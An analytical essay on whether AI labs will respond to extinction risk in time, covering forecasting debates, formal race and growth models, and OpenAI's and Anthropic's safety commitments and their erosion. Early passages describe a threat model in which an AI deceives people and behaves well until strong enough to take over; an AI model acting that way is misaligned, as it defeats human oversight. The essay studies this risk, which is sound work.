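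Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had pictured a small team building AGI in a basement, with little effect on the world until the last moment. Society would then have had no reason to react early, but AI did not develop that way. This is a good reply to that scenario but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's essay, where he also considered a flood of alarming results and expected people to go on disagreeing. He was at least partly wrong to predict that prestigious heads of AI research groups would still be dismissing talk of extinction. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, in which Shah discussed his work at Google DeepMind, noted that the company's own chief executive had said he was worried about extinction.

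The claim about agreement has held up better. Yudkowsky proposed a test for people who think the evidence is too uncertain to act on. Would they act if everyone else shared their estimate of when AGI would arrive and thought a certain response was appropriate? If so, uncertainty about AI was never what held them back. A lab's leader might fail this test for a different reason from the students. A student who leaves a smoky room alone risks only embarrassment, but a lab that slows down alone may lose the race, even if everyone has heard the alarm.

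### Five premises

The hope that developers will respond in time rests on five premises, though neither Schubert, Shah nor Barnett lists them in this form:

1. The danger shows itself before it is irreversible.
2. Leaders notice and revise their beliefs.
3. Revised beliefs turn into resources.
4. The resources buy safety in time.
5. Rivals do not cancel the gain.

If each of the five premises had a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 33 percent. Even if a premise failed, disaster might not follow, because the danger may be smaller than feared. Shah's 90 percent estimate also includes that possibility, since he doubted some of the standard arguments that AI would turn against people.

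### Does the danger show itself in time?

Shah thought that if AI caused extinction, it would almost certainly do so by deceiving people. He strongly expected that an earlier system would have tried the same thing and been caught. But a capable system with harmful aims has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed. If so, good behaviour by current models is weak evidence of how later models will behave.

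In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in 2026, Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, accepted much of this objection. He said safety methods have to keep working when AI goes from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and that the success of current methods is little evidence about that step. But he expected researchers to see many of the problems in advance. They can already study how to oversee work that is hard for people to check. The interview was recorded on December 4, 2025, according to Wiblin, the host, before the incidents of 2026 tested this premise more severely.

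The disagreement is largely about how fast AI will advance. In 2019 Shah put the chance of doom at about 70 percent, or perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to vastly above it in a week. In the later interview he expected capability to rise smoothly as developers add computing power and labour. But he noted that once AI does much of the research, progress could still be very fast in calendar time, which is the timescale boards and regulators work on. He also thought that a model's tendency to do harm could change sharply from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. A lab could therefore forecast its next model's abilities fairly well and still be surprised by how it behaves.

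Developers could choose in advance what to treat as a warning. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would signal that AGI was coming. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that there may not be enough time between these achievements and AGI. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms because of childhood drills, so developers might also need to practice responding to a signal, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Practice would reduce hesitation, but the signal would still have to come early enough.

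### Do leaders notice and change their minds?

A leader can see a warning and explain it away. *Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, and people whose income and standing depend on a project have a motive to discount evidence against it. Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI researchers who say that nothing useful can be done about safety yet. He suggested that they might find this belief comfortable because it leaves them free to work on what interests them more. Shah expected MIRI to raise the same objection to his own faith in developers.

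*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a passage cut from a report on AI research and human survival, discusses biases that had held up when psychologists repeated the experiments. One is that people often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Another is that people tend to underestimate dangers to themselves. This weakens Shah's point that developers will be careful because they would die too, since fear for one's own life motivates only people who think the danger is real.

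These writers apply general findings about human judgement to AI developers, but they do not measure whether developers with more money at stake are less worried. Motives can also bias people towards worry, since a safety researcher's salary may depend on the danger being serious. Motivated reasoning is a good reason to distrust the conclusions of people with a stake in the answer, but it doesn't show which conclusion is correct. Shah acknowledged in the later interview that people inside companies have biases, and he recommended outside auditors who know the technical details.

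The same interview contains some evidence that people in labs change their minds. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about the risks and ask what had changed their views on safety. Shah recalled that, with perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in capabilities, such as GPT-4, so it did not take an accident or an official alarm to change their minds. However, the answers come from researchers rather than chief executives, and they do not show how many people never changed their minds or whether those who did changed their work. An impressive new model is also an ambiguous signal for a leader in a race, because it makes both the danger and the prize seem closer.

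### Do changed beliefs bring resources?

In 2019 Shah based his argument on what a developer stood to lose. Six years later, with experience at a large company, he was less flattering, telling 80,000 Hours that outsiders would do best to think of an AI company as apathetic, even though some people there care. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it speaks, and a change that improves safety may unexpectedly damage something else. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, and anyone proposing another has to explain exactly what to do and why it won't interfere with the other requirements.

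Shah described his team's role as advisory. It can recommend against releasing a model, but if Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees, his decision stands. One worried executive may therefore affect spending more than a hundred worried researchers. Shah also pointed out that DeepMind had paid for an AGI safety team since well before he joined, although nothing obliged it to. He still thought catastrophic misalignment unlikely and expected people to deal with problems as they appeared, but he had become more guarded about how readily a company would respond.

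Leaders who believe in the danger can also sincerely plan to act later and never do it. When MIRI was short of money, Yudkowsky noticed that people who had donated one year were likely to donate the next, while people who planned to give "next year" were often still planning it a year later. He advised students who planned to give later in life to start with about five dollars every three months, so that postponing would not become a habit. Companies differ from donors, but a lab that promises to shift resources to safety once its models become dangerous can postpone the shift in the same way. Small, regular transfers now would be better evidence that it will follow through than a promise of a large one later.

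### Do the resources buy safety in time?

Spending more on safety doesn't help if the problem takes ten years of thought and the lab has only two years to solve it. The usual answer is that AI will do much of the thinking. Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, attributed this approach to all the AI companies.

Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, argued that it might work because judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. People should therefore be able to tell whether an AI slightly cleverer than themselves is behaving badly, and correct it in training. They can then use that AI to help oversee a still cleverer one, and so on. Each step works only if the judges can follow what they are judging. Shah said he first became worried about AI because future systems might make arguments that people struggle to follow,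 and that current systems have not yet tested this.

Shah nevertheless thought that AI able to speed up capability research should speed up safety research about as much, because the two kinds of work are so similar, provided the lab is willing to spend the computing power. A lab would then have to give up the most computing power for safety just when using it for capability research could extend its lead fastest. Shah was less hopeful about governance, which needs different skills and which governments may be unwilling to hand to AI. A lab could therefore solve a technical problem before any rule required its rivals to use the solution.

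### Do rivals cancel the gain?

When AI Impacts asked whether competition would push developers to build stronger AI in spite of safety failures, Shah thought this was "somewhat untrue". He argued that an AI disaster would also destroy whoever caused it, whereas a nuclear power gains something from being able to destroy its enemy. Even if the United States and China each believed that the first to reach AGI would win the universe, he thought both would take fewer risks because extinction would be worse than losing. He also doubted that there would be such a prize, because he expected a lead in AI to bring power gradually, with no moment of victory.

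In the terms of the 2013 model, Shah was assuming low enmity and a small reward for coming first. Teams in the model choose to be safe under those conditions, so his conclusion follows if his assumptions are right. If they are wrong, even labs that aren't reckless may cut corners, each giving up a little caution for a little speed because it believes its own contribution to the danger is small. Schubert lists this kind of free-riding among the reasons to expect sleepwalking.

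A rule that applies to every lab would answer the objection that rivals can cancel the gain from one lab's caution. Barnett's evidence about governments is relevant because if politicians respond to the danger with such a rule, a careful lab need not lose ground to a careless one, at least within one country. Shah also preferred measures that don't require a company to act alone, and he thought an industry standard would be much more stable. Both optimists' answers therefore depend on people other than the lab's own leaders.

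### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A public forecast can change the chance of the event it concerns. Schubert thought this was one reason people predict disasters instead of merely warning of them. The warning "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" alarms no one, because everybody knows that somebody will act. The prediction "there will probably be a disaster" is more frightening, and it becomes false if it frightens people into action.

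In an invented example, precautions would cut the chance of a disaster from 60 to 10 percent, but developers will take them only if a respected forecaster puts the chance at 50 percent or higher. Any forecast of at least 50 percent makes the true chance 10 percent, and any lower forecast makes it 60, so no single figure she announces can be right. If developers respond gradually instead, she may be able to account for their response. For example, if the true chance is 60 percent minus half of whatever she announces, she can announce 40 percent and be correct.

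*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, which builds on Schubert's post, recommends conditional predictions for this reason. In the first example the forecaster could say "60 percent without precautions and 10 percent with them", and both numbers would be right whatever the developers did. A conditional forecast also separates disagreement about how dangerous AI is from disagreement about how people will behave, which a single number mixes together.

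Schubert noted that optimism can defeat itself in the same way. If labs and governments read that they will respond to the danger, they may relax and not respond. Barnett's evidence from 2023 has a related weakness. He inferred from the timing that advances in language models, more than any push by effective altruists, had caused the surge of concern. But two of his examples, the statement about extinction and an open letter calling for a pause, were themselves warnings, so people may have paid attention partly because others, who feared the danger would be ignored, had spoken up.

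This makes the dispute hard to settle by waiting. Suppose that on one account AI is harmless and the chance of avoiding disaster is 99 percent, while on the other AI is very dangerous but precautions raise that chance to 90 percent. Someone who initially thought the two accounts equally likely, and then saw no disaster, should raise their confidence in the harmless one only to 52 percent. If the disaster were extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Evidence is available much earlier on what a lab knew, when its leaders changed their minds, and where its staff and computing power went afterwards.

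## 2019 to 2024: race models in which safety can change

A lab may move staff into safety work because its leader has become frightened, because it is copying a successful competitor, or because it has learned that its closest rival is weaker than it thought. Between 2019 and 2024, theorists built models in which safety changes for reasons like these. The models help interpret the labs' record because they show how safety investment can rise or fall while everyone's estimate of the danger stays the same.

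### A race of many rounds

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled a race of W steps between two developers. In every round, each developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs c and advances the developer one step, while playing UNSAFE costs nothing and advances it s steps, where s is greater than 1. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, a developer that always plays UNSAFE finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100.

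In each round, developers divide a benefit b from the products they already sell, in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete the last step collects a much larger prize, B, and two developers that finish together split it. In each round, outsiders detect an UNSAFE developer with probability p_fo, and its products then earn nothing in that round. A developer that is always UNSAFE also suffers a disaster with probability p_r and loses everything it has gained, while one that is UNSAFE half the time faces half that probability.

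Han and colleagues compared three strategies. An always-safe developer plays SAFE in every round, and an always-unsafe developer never does. A conditionally safe developer plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

These developers imitate one another rather than work out which strategy is best. From time to time, one developer in a population of usually 100 compares its average payoff with another's. The higher the other's payoff is relative to its own, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. At the imitation strength used in most of the examples, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more per round and a 50 percent chance of copying one that earns the same. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculated how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

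### When the race is short

A race counts as short if the prize, spread over the rounds, is far larger than the income from products. One of the paper's examples has W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a 50 percent chance of being found out. Its formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| Developer | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 1.8 |
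| Always unsafe, p_r = 0.6 | 60.5 | 30.6 |
| Always unsafe, p_r = 0.9 | 15.1 | 7.7 |

Two safe developers share the prize, so each earns 50 per round from it, plus 2 from products, and pays 1 for precautions. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time a safe developer would need. It earns 150 per round from the prize and 1.2 from products, but when p_r is 0.6 it has only a 40 percent chance of keeping the money.

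At p_r = 0.6, two safe developers do much better than two unsafe ones (51 versus 30.6), but each developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so unsafe conduct spreads. At p_r = 0.9, a developer earns more by matching its rival. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 7.7 by being unsafe and only 1.8 by being safe.

To predict which strategy will spread in such a case, Han and colleagues compared the strategies' average payoffs against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. At p_r = 0.9, the safe strategy averages 26.4 and the unsafe strategy 11.4. At p_r = 0.6, the safe strategy still averages 26.4, but the unsafe strategy averages 45.5.

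The general condition is easy to derive if we ignore the small income from products and measure everything in units of B/W. A safe developer earns ½ against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns s against a safe rival and s/2 against an unsafe one, both multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − p_r. Safe conduct spreads when

½ > (1 − p_r) × 3s/2, and therefore when p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

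The developers as a group are better off if all are safe when ½ > (1 − p_r) × s/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, this requires a chance of disaster above 33 percent, while safe conduct spreads only above 78 percent. Between these thresholds, every developer would gain if all were safe, but copying leads them all to be unsafe. Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. The range widens with more competitors. With five developers, safe conduct spreads only above 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

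The conditional strategy doesn't help in a short race. In the first round, the unsafe developer gains half a step on its conditionally safe rival. The rival then matches its speed but never catches up, and so loses the prize. Inspections also do little, because an unsafe developer that gets caught loses only its product income. Han and colleagues found the same result even when one detection cost a developer all its later product income, so a penalty in this model would have to threaten the prize to deter anyone.

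### When the race is long

If the finish is very far away, the prize adds almost nothing to the average payoff per round, so developers compete for income from products. A conditionally safe developer loses only one round to an unsafe rival before it becomes unsafe too. With the same costs and benefits but no chance of detection, always-safe behavior spreads only if p_r is above 64 percent, while conditional safety spreads if p_r is above 25 percent.

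The 25 percent threshold depends on a questionable assumption in the published payoffs. When a conditionally safe developer faces an unsafe rival, both are unsafe in nearly every round, but the payoffs expose only the rival to the disaster. If both faced the same risk, the threshold would be 50 percent, the same level above which developers as a group are better off being safe. Retaliation would still help in a long race, but by less than in the original figures.

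Detection matters much more in a long race than in a short one, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever outsiders catch an unsafe rival. At a 50 percent chance of detection, always-safe conduct spreads no matter how small the chance of disaster (p_r) is. Han and colleagues consider this too cautious when p_r is below 33 percent, since developers would then earn more if all of them were unsafe, and they suggest that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But their measure of welfare covers only the developers. In the main model a disaster ruins the developer that caused it, and in an extension it also harms that developer's rivals. Neither version includes losses to anyone outside the race, so the advice does not carry over to a technology that might kill everyone.

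### What copying can and cannot explain

In the model of Han and colleagues, safety changes because developers imitate whoever is doing well. The chance of disaster is constant, and no developer estimates it. Unsafe developers become rare only if disasters lower their average earnings and other developers notice the lower earnings. The model could describe small accidents, such as a data leak that drives away one company's customers, but not extinction, because no developers would be left to imitate the safe ones.

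In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that this approach leaves out strategic choice and relies on a process like natural selection to weed out unsafe developers. The objection is strong for AI labs. A population of a hundred can learn what works over many races, but a handful of labs in a single race may not have time to.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race among developers that compete only with their neighbours in a network. When every developer had four neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few developers had very many connections and most had few, unsafe conduct became less common under almost all the conditions they tried, in both short and long races. They concluded that rules aimed at a well-connected minority might change the conduct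 of a whole industry. Even a small number of labs can copy one another, and some attract more attention than others, so a prominent lab's decision to invest in safety might spread to labs whose leaders are no more worried than before.

### Mistakes about a rival

Robert Trager, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and Nicholas Emery-Xu have worked, in different groupings, on models in which developers have more foresight. In these models, a state or company decides how much safety to give up for performance, given what it knows about its rival.

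A leader that overestimates its rival may take more risk than it needs to win. In the simplest case of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with no luck and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals the lead it thinks it has. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.4 but thinks it is ahead by only 0.1. Although it would win at either safety level, it chooses 0.1 instead of 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 90 percent.

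A developer that learns it is far behind may instead become more careful. With enmity at 0.5, a team that is 0.1 behind chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the leader chooses 0.2. If the gap is 0.4, the laggard chooses 0.4 and the leader 0.8. The laggard has little hope of overtaking and finds a careful rival's success acceptable, so it takes fewer risks, which allows the leader to be more careful too. At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions however far behind it is, although a wide gap still allows the leader to be careful.

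Emery-Xu and colleagues give the American response to Soviet missiles as an example of overestimation. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev had apparently hoped that the Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind. In the model, they might have done so if he had proved his claim, but his unproven boast left them afraid that they were behind and unsure by how much.

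The American missile total passed 1,000 by 1965, four years after the error came to light. Correcting the belief did not undo the build-up that the belief had helped to start. The example is limited because a missile count measures how fast a country arms but is weak evidence of how carefully it does so. Still, an AI lab that cuts safety work because it overestimates a rival may also fail to restore that work after learning the truth.

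Emery-Xu and colleagues also come close to modelling concern about catastrophe. In one extension, states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, which the paper links to democracy and autocracy. Expected safety rises or stays the same as states, on average, consider a disaster worse. But a very concerned state takes fewer precautions against a less concerned rival than it would against one like itself. Each state's level of concern is fixed before the race begins, so the model can compare states with different levels of concern but cannot show what happens when a state becomes more concerned during the race.

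### Waiting for safer technology

Developers in the models above have no reason to expect that waiting will make the technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which it can, because technical knowledge may grow over time. Two states each have a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which both can see. In every period, a state may deploy the technology or wait, and it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and runs no risk.

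The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster costs both states 1. Suppose both states are at level 2 and are considering a cautious version of the technology. In an invented example that fits the model's rules, each attempt has a 9 percent chance of winning, a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. If both states wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of winning safely, so waiting is worth −e/2. One attempt now is worth −0.01 − 0.9 × e/2. The attempt is better only if

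0.05e > 0.01, or e > 0.2.

Below that level of enmity, both states wait and the chance of disaster is zero. In the 2013 model, by contrast, two teams that know they are exactly equal take no precautions unless enmity is zero. A state that waits gives up some chance of winning now but can still win later, with a safer technology.

A state that has fallen behind may be less patient. The best version of the technology available to it is crude, and dangerous because the state understands it poorly. If the state's enmity is high and the crude version has a fair chance of success, it deploys at once, though it may become more careful if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. If enmity is only moderate, or the crude version has no real chance of success, the state waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches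 up. Learning that it is behind therefore reduces the danger only when the state's enmity is moderate or it has no real chance of winning.

Spending on safety is also an unreliable measure of safety in this model. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version they can build if each use has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the risk is below about 17 percent, they use it at every stage of the race. Researchers who cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would then use the technology. Once the states use the most powerful version at every stage, further improvements in its safety reduce the danger. States with higher enmity reach that point sooner, so they benefit more reliably from safety research than states with lower enmity.

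Repeated decisions also make bargains possible. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager examine a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Their precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which offers civilian technology to countries that renounce the bomb. A cash payment may not work, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten to resume the race. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. A static model can't represent this threat because it ends before anyone could carry it out.

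### Becoming rich enough to be careful

Growth economists have proposed another reason for safety spending to rise. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, 2024) model a society that weighs higher consumption against the risk of extinction. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, but they can still lose everything by dying. They should therefore become willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety.

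The case for spending a larger share on safety as wealth grows depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma). Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more unit if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The case requires γ to be greater than 1.

In Jones's simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because at that point the expected loss of life cancels the gain from growth. Suppose a year of life is initially worth 6 times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the value of additional wealth falls faster as people get richer, so with the same benefits and danger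 society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent.

In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, society can spend part of its output on safety as it grows. A simplified version of their argument uses two variables: A, the level of technology, which determines how much society can produce, and x, the share of output that people consume. They spend the rest, 1 − x, on safety. The hazard rate (the chance per year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet) is proportional to A^α x^β. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how strongly safety spending reduces the danger.

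If we treat the value of survival as constant, society should spend on safety until the last unit spent does as much good as the last unit consumed. This gives

x proportional to A^(−(α + γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)).

When α is 0 and γ is 1, the exponent is zero and the best safety share never changes, however rich society becomes. Now let γ and β both be 2, start with 20 percent of output going to safety, and let technology improve eightfold:

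| How danger grows with technology | Best safety share afterwards | Consumption | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (α = 0) | 60 percent | 4 times as high | a quarter |
| In proportion (α = 1) | 80 percent | twice as high | half |
| With its cube (α = 3) | 95 percent | half as high | twice as high |

Wealth is the only factor in the first row. In the last row, society spends almost everything on safety and is still in twice as much danger, because the danger grows faster with technology than safety spending can reduce it. The hazard rate can fall only if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. A rising safety share therefore doesn't prove that risk is falling, even when society makes the best possible choice.

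These results assume a planner who decides for everyone and counts everyone's survival. A competing lab collects most of the profit from its own speed but bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. In the second row, a decision-maker who counted only a thousandth of the value of survival would want to consume ten times the planner's share, or 200 percent of output. That is impossible, so it would consume all output and spend nothing on safety. A company's growing revenue also differs from a person's growing consumption. An executive may become rich enough to value survival more than another million dollars, but a lab can spend its next billion on chips that keep it ahead of a rival. A richer lab could invest more in safety, but these models don't show that it would do so under competition.

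### What changes, and what nobody learns

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Strategies, as developers copy success | The chance of disaster from unsafe conduct |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Nothing within one race, though information about capability differs between races | How safety affects the risk, and how much each state minds disaster |
| Stafford and colleagues | Technical knowledge, which makes a given version safer | The risk at each level of knowledge, which both sides know |
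| Jones; Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Wealth, technology and, in the second paper, the safety share | How technology and safety spending determine the risk |

No leader in these models discovers that AI is more dangerous than they thought. The closest case is the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which states learn how to make the technology safer but know from the start how risky each attempt would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest extending their model so that states hold private beliefs about decisiveness, meaning how reliably the stronger side wins. Rivals could then disagree about the race while still agreeing about the danger.

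The payoffs from the short race give a rough idea of what a change of belief could do. Suppose a developer chooses its strategy deliberately and raises its estimate of p_r from 60 to 90 percent. If its rival is safe, the developer's payoff from being unsafe falls from 60.5 to 15.1, while its payoff from being safe stays at 51, so it should switch to SAFE. If its rival is unsafe, the developer should stay unsafe, because being unsafe still has the higher payoff, at 7.7 compared with 1.8.

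## 2015 to June 2026: safety promises and what became of them

In a race, a developer may take precautions only if it expects its rival to do the same. A lab can try to create that expectation with a *commitment*, a published promise about its future conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic have made several, and anyone can compare them with what the companies did later.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

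Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they thought Google's purchase of DeepMind had put AI under dangerous corporate control, according to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

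In the 2013 model's terms, OpenAI was promising to have almost no enmity towards a careful rival. Teams with no enmity in that model take complete precautions, because they lose nothing when a careful rival wins. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly lists the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

But before the clause took effect, OpenAI would have to judge that the rival was careful and shared its values, that the rival would probably succeed within two years, and that it would get there before OpenAI. The Charter gives no outsider a say in these judgements. OpenAI could also avoid ever having to stop racing by staying ahead, and the same Charter requires it to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

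No lab seems to have claimed publicly that it met the condition in OpenAI's charter. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises a commentator's argument that Anthropic meets it and that OpenAI should therefore give way. Even if OpenAI agreed about Anthropic's values, it could reply that Anthropic is no closer to AGI than OpenAI. Forecasts that AGI is near usually apply to every leading lab, so they rarely identify one that the others should help.

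In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the Charter's clause about dropping out of the race to help a competitor, Euronews (2026) reported, although the Charter was still on the company's website in late June. Altman had written on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and he proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. Sharing finished products may spread power more evenly, but unlike the Charter's clause, it doesn't remove a competitor from the race.

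### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI warned that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and admitted that it had no way to control them. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

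The promise covers 20 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount is fixed and its share of the company's total falls as the company grows. The promise also gives no yearly schedule. Suppose OpenAI started with 1,000 units a year and doubled its supply every year. On the most generous reading, the work would receive 200 units every year, which is 20 percent of the company's computing power in the first year and 2.5 percent in the fourth. If the 20 percent was a total for all four years, spread evenly, the work would receive 50 units a year, and its share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. A fixed amount can't ensure that safety progress increases relative to capability progress, which OpenAI had called important in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

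OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that week, and the company reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised computing power (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders reviewed the team's budget every quarter, as they did other teams' budgets, and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent.

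OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams to contribute", so work elsewhere might count toward the target. But it had called the new team its main research bet, and it is hard to see why it would refuse that team's requests if it was trying to meet the target. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

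OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike on social media. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They also described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. In the parts of the reply that Kahn quotes, they neither confirm nor dispute the shortfall.

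The timing suggests that the team's resources depended on its standing inside the company. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage grew worse afterwards, because the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said that the trouble had existed from the beginning. On both accounts, the team was short of resources without anyone at OpenAI announcing that extinction had become less likely. The company stopped mentioning safety in its mission statement in 2024 (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*), but this is weak evidence of a change in belief.

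### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to be the more careful lab. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) tied precautions to what its models could do. Anthropic borrowed the policy's numbered levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which then included all of Anthropic's, showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic counted thousands of deaths as a catastrophe, so the policy covered disasters far smaller than extinction.

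Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause development or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would not treat other companies' dangerous models as a reason to relax its own precautions, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of GovAI, which studies AI governance. From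 then on, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The promise to pause therefore depended on what rivals did sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it.

Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and published the lapses it found, on a page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have underestimated it. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk and changed several of the rules. For example, it extended the required testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Few companies publish such a list about themselves, but Anthropic also judged for itself how much each lapse mattered.

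### The level that Anthropic did not define

The 2023 policy did not yet define ASL-4, but Anthropic promised to define it and set tests for its warning signs before training any ASL-3 model. Without this commitment, the company could build a model that needed stronger protection before deciding how to recognise one.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested Opus 4 might help a novice make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic had still not published the ASL-4 tests it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises.

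A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 version had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that a general description of those abilities was not the set of warning tests Anthropic had promised. When the journalist asked what a commitment was worth if a company could withdraw it so quietly, the spokesperson said changes had to go through a defined process, including board approval.

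The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that Anthropic dropped its promise to write the definition on March 31, 2025, less than two months before it released the model. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The policy in force in May therefore did not require the definition. This settles only part of the dispute, because the original deadline was the start of training at that level, and a model released in May may already have been in training in March. Anthropic's public summary of the March revision mentions a new promise to reconsider all the thresholds periodically, but not the promise it replaced.

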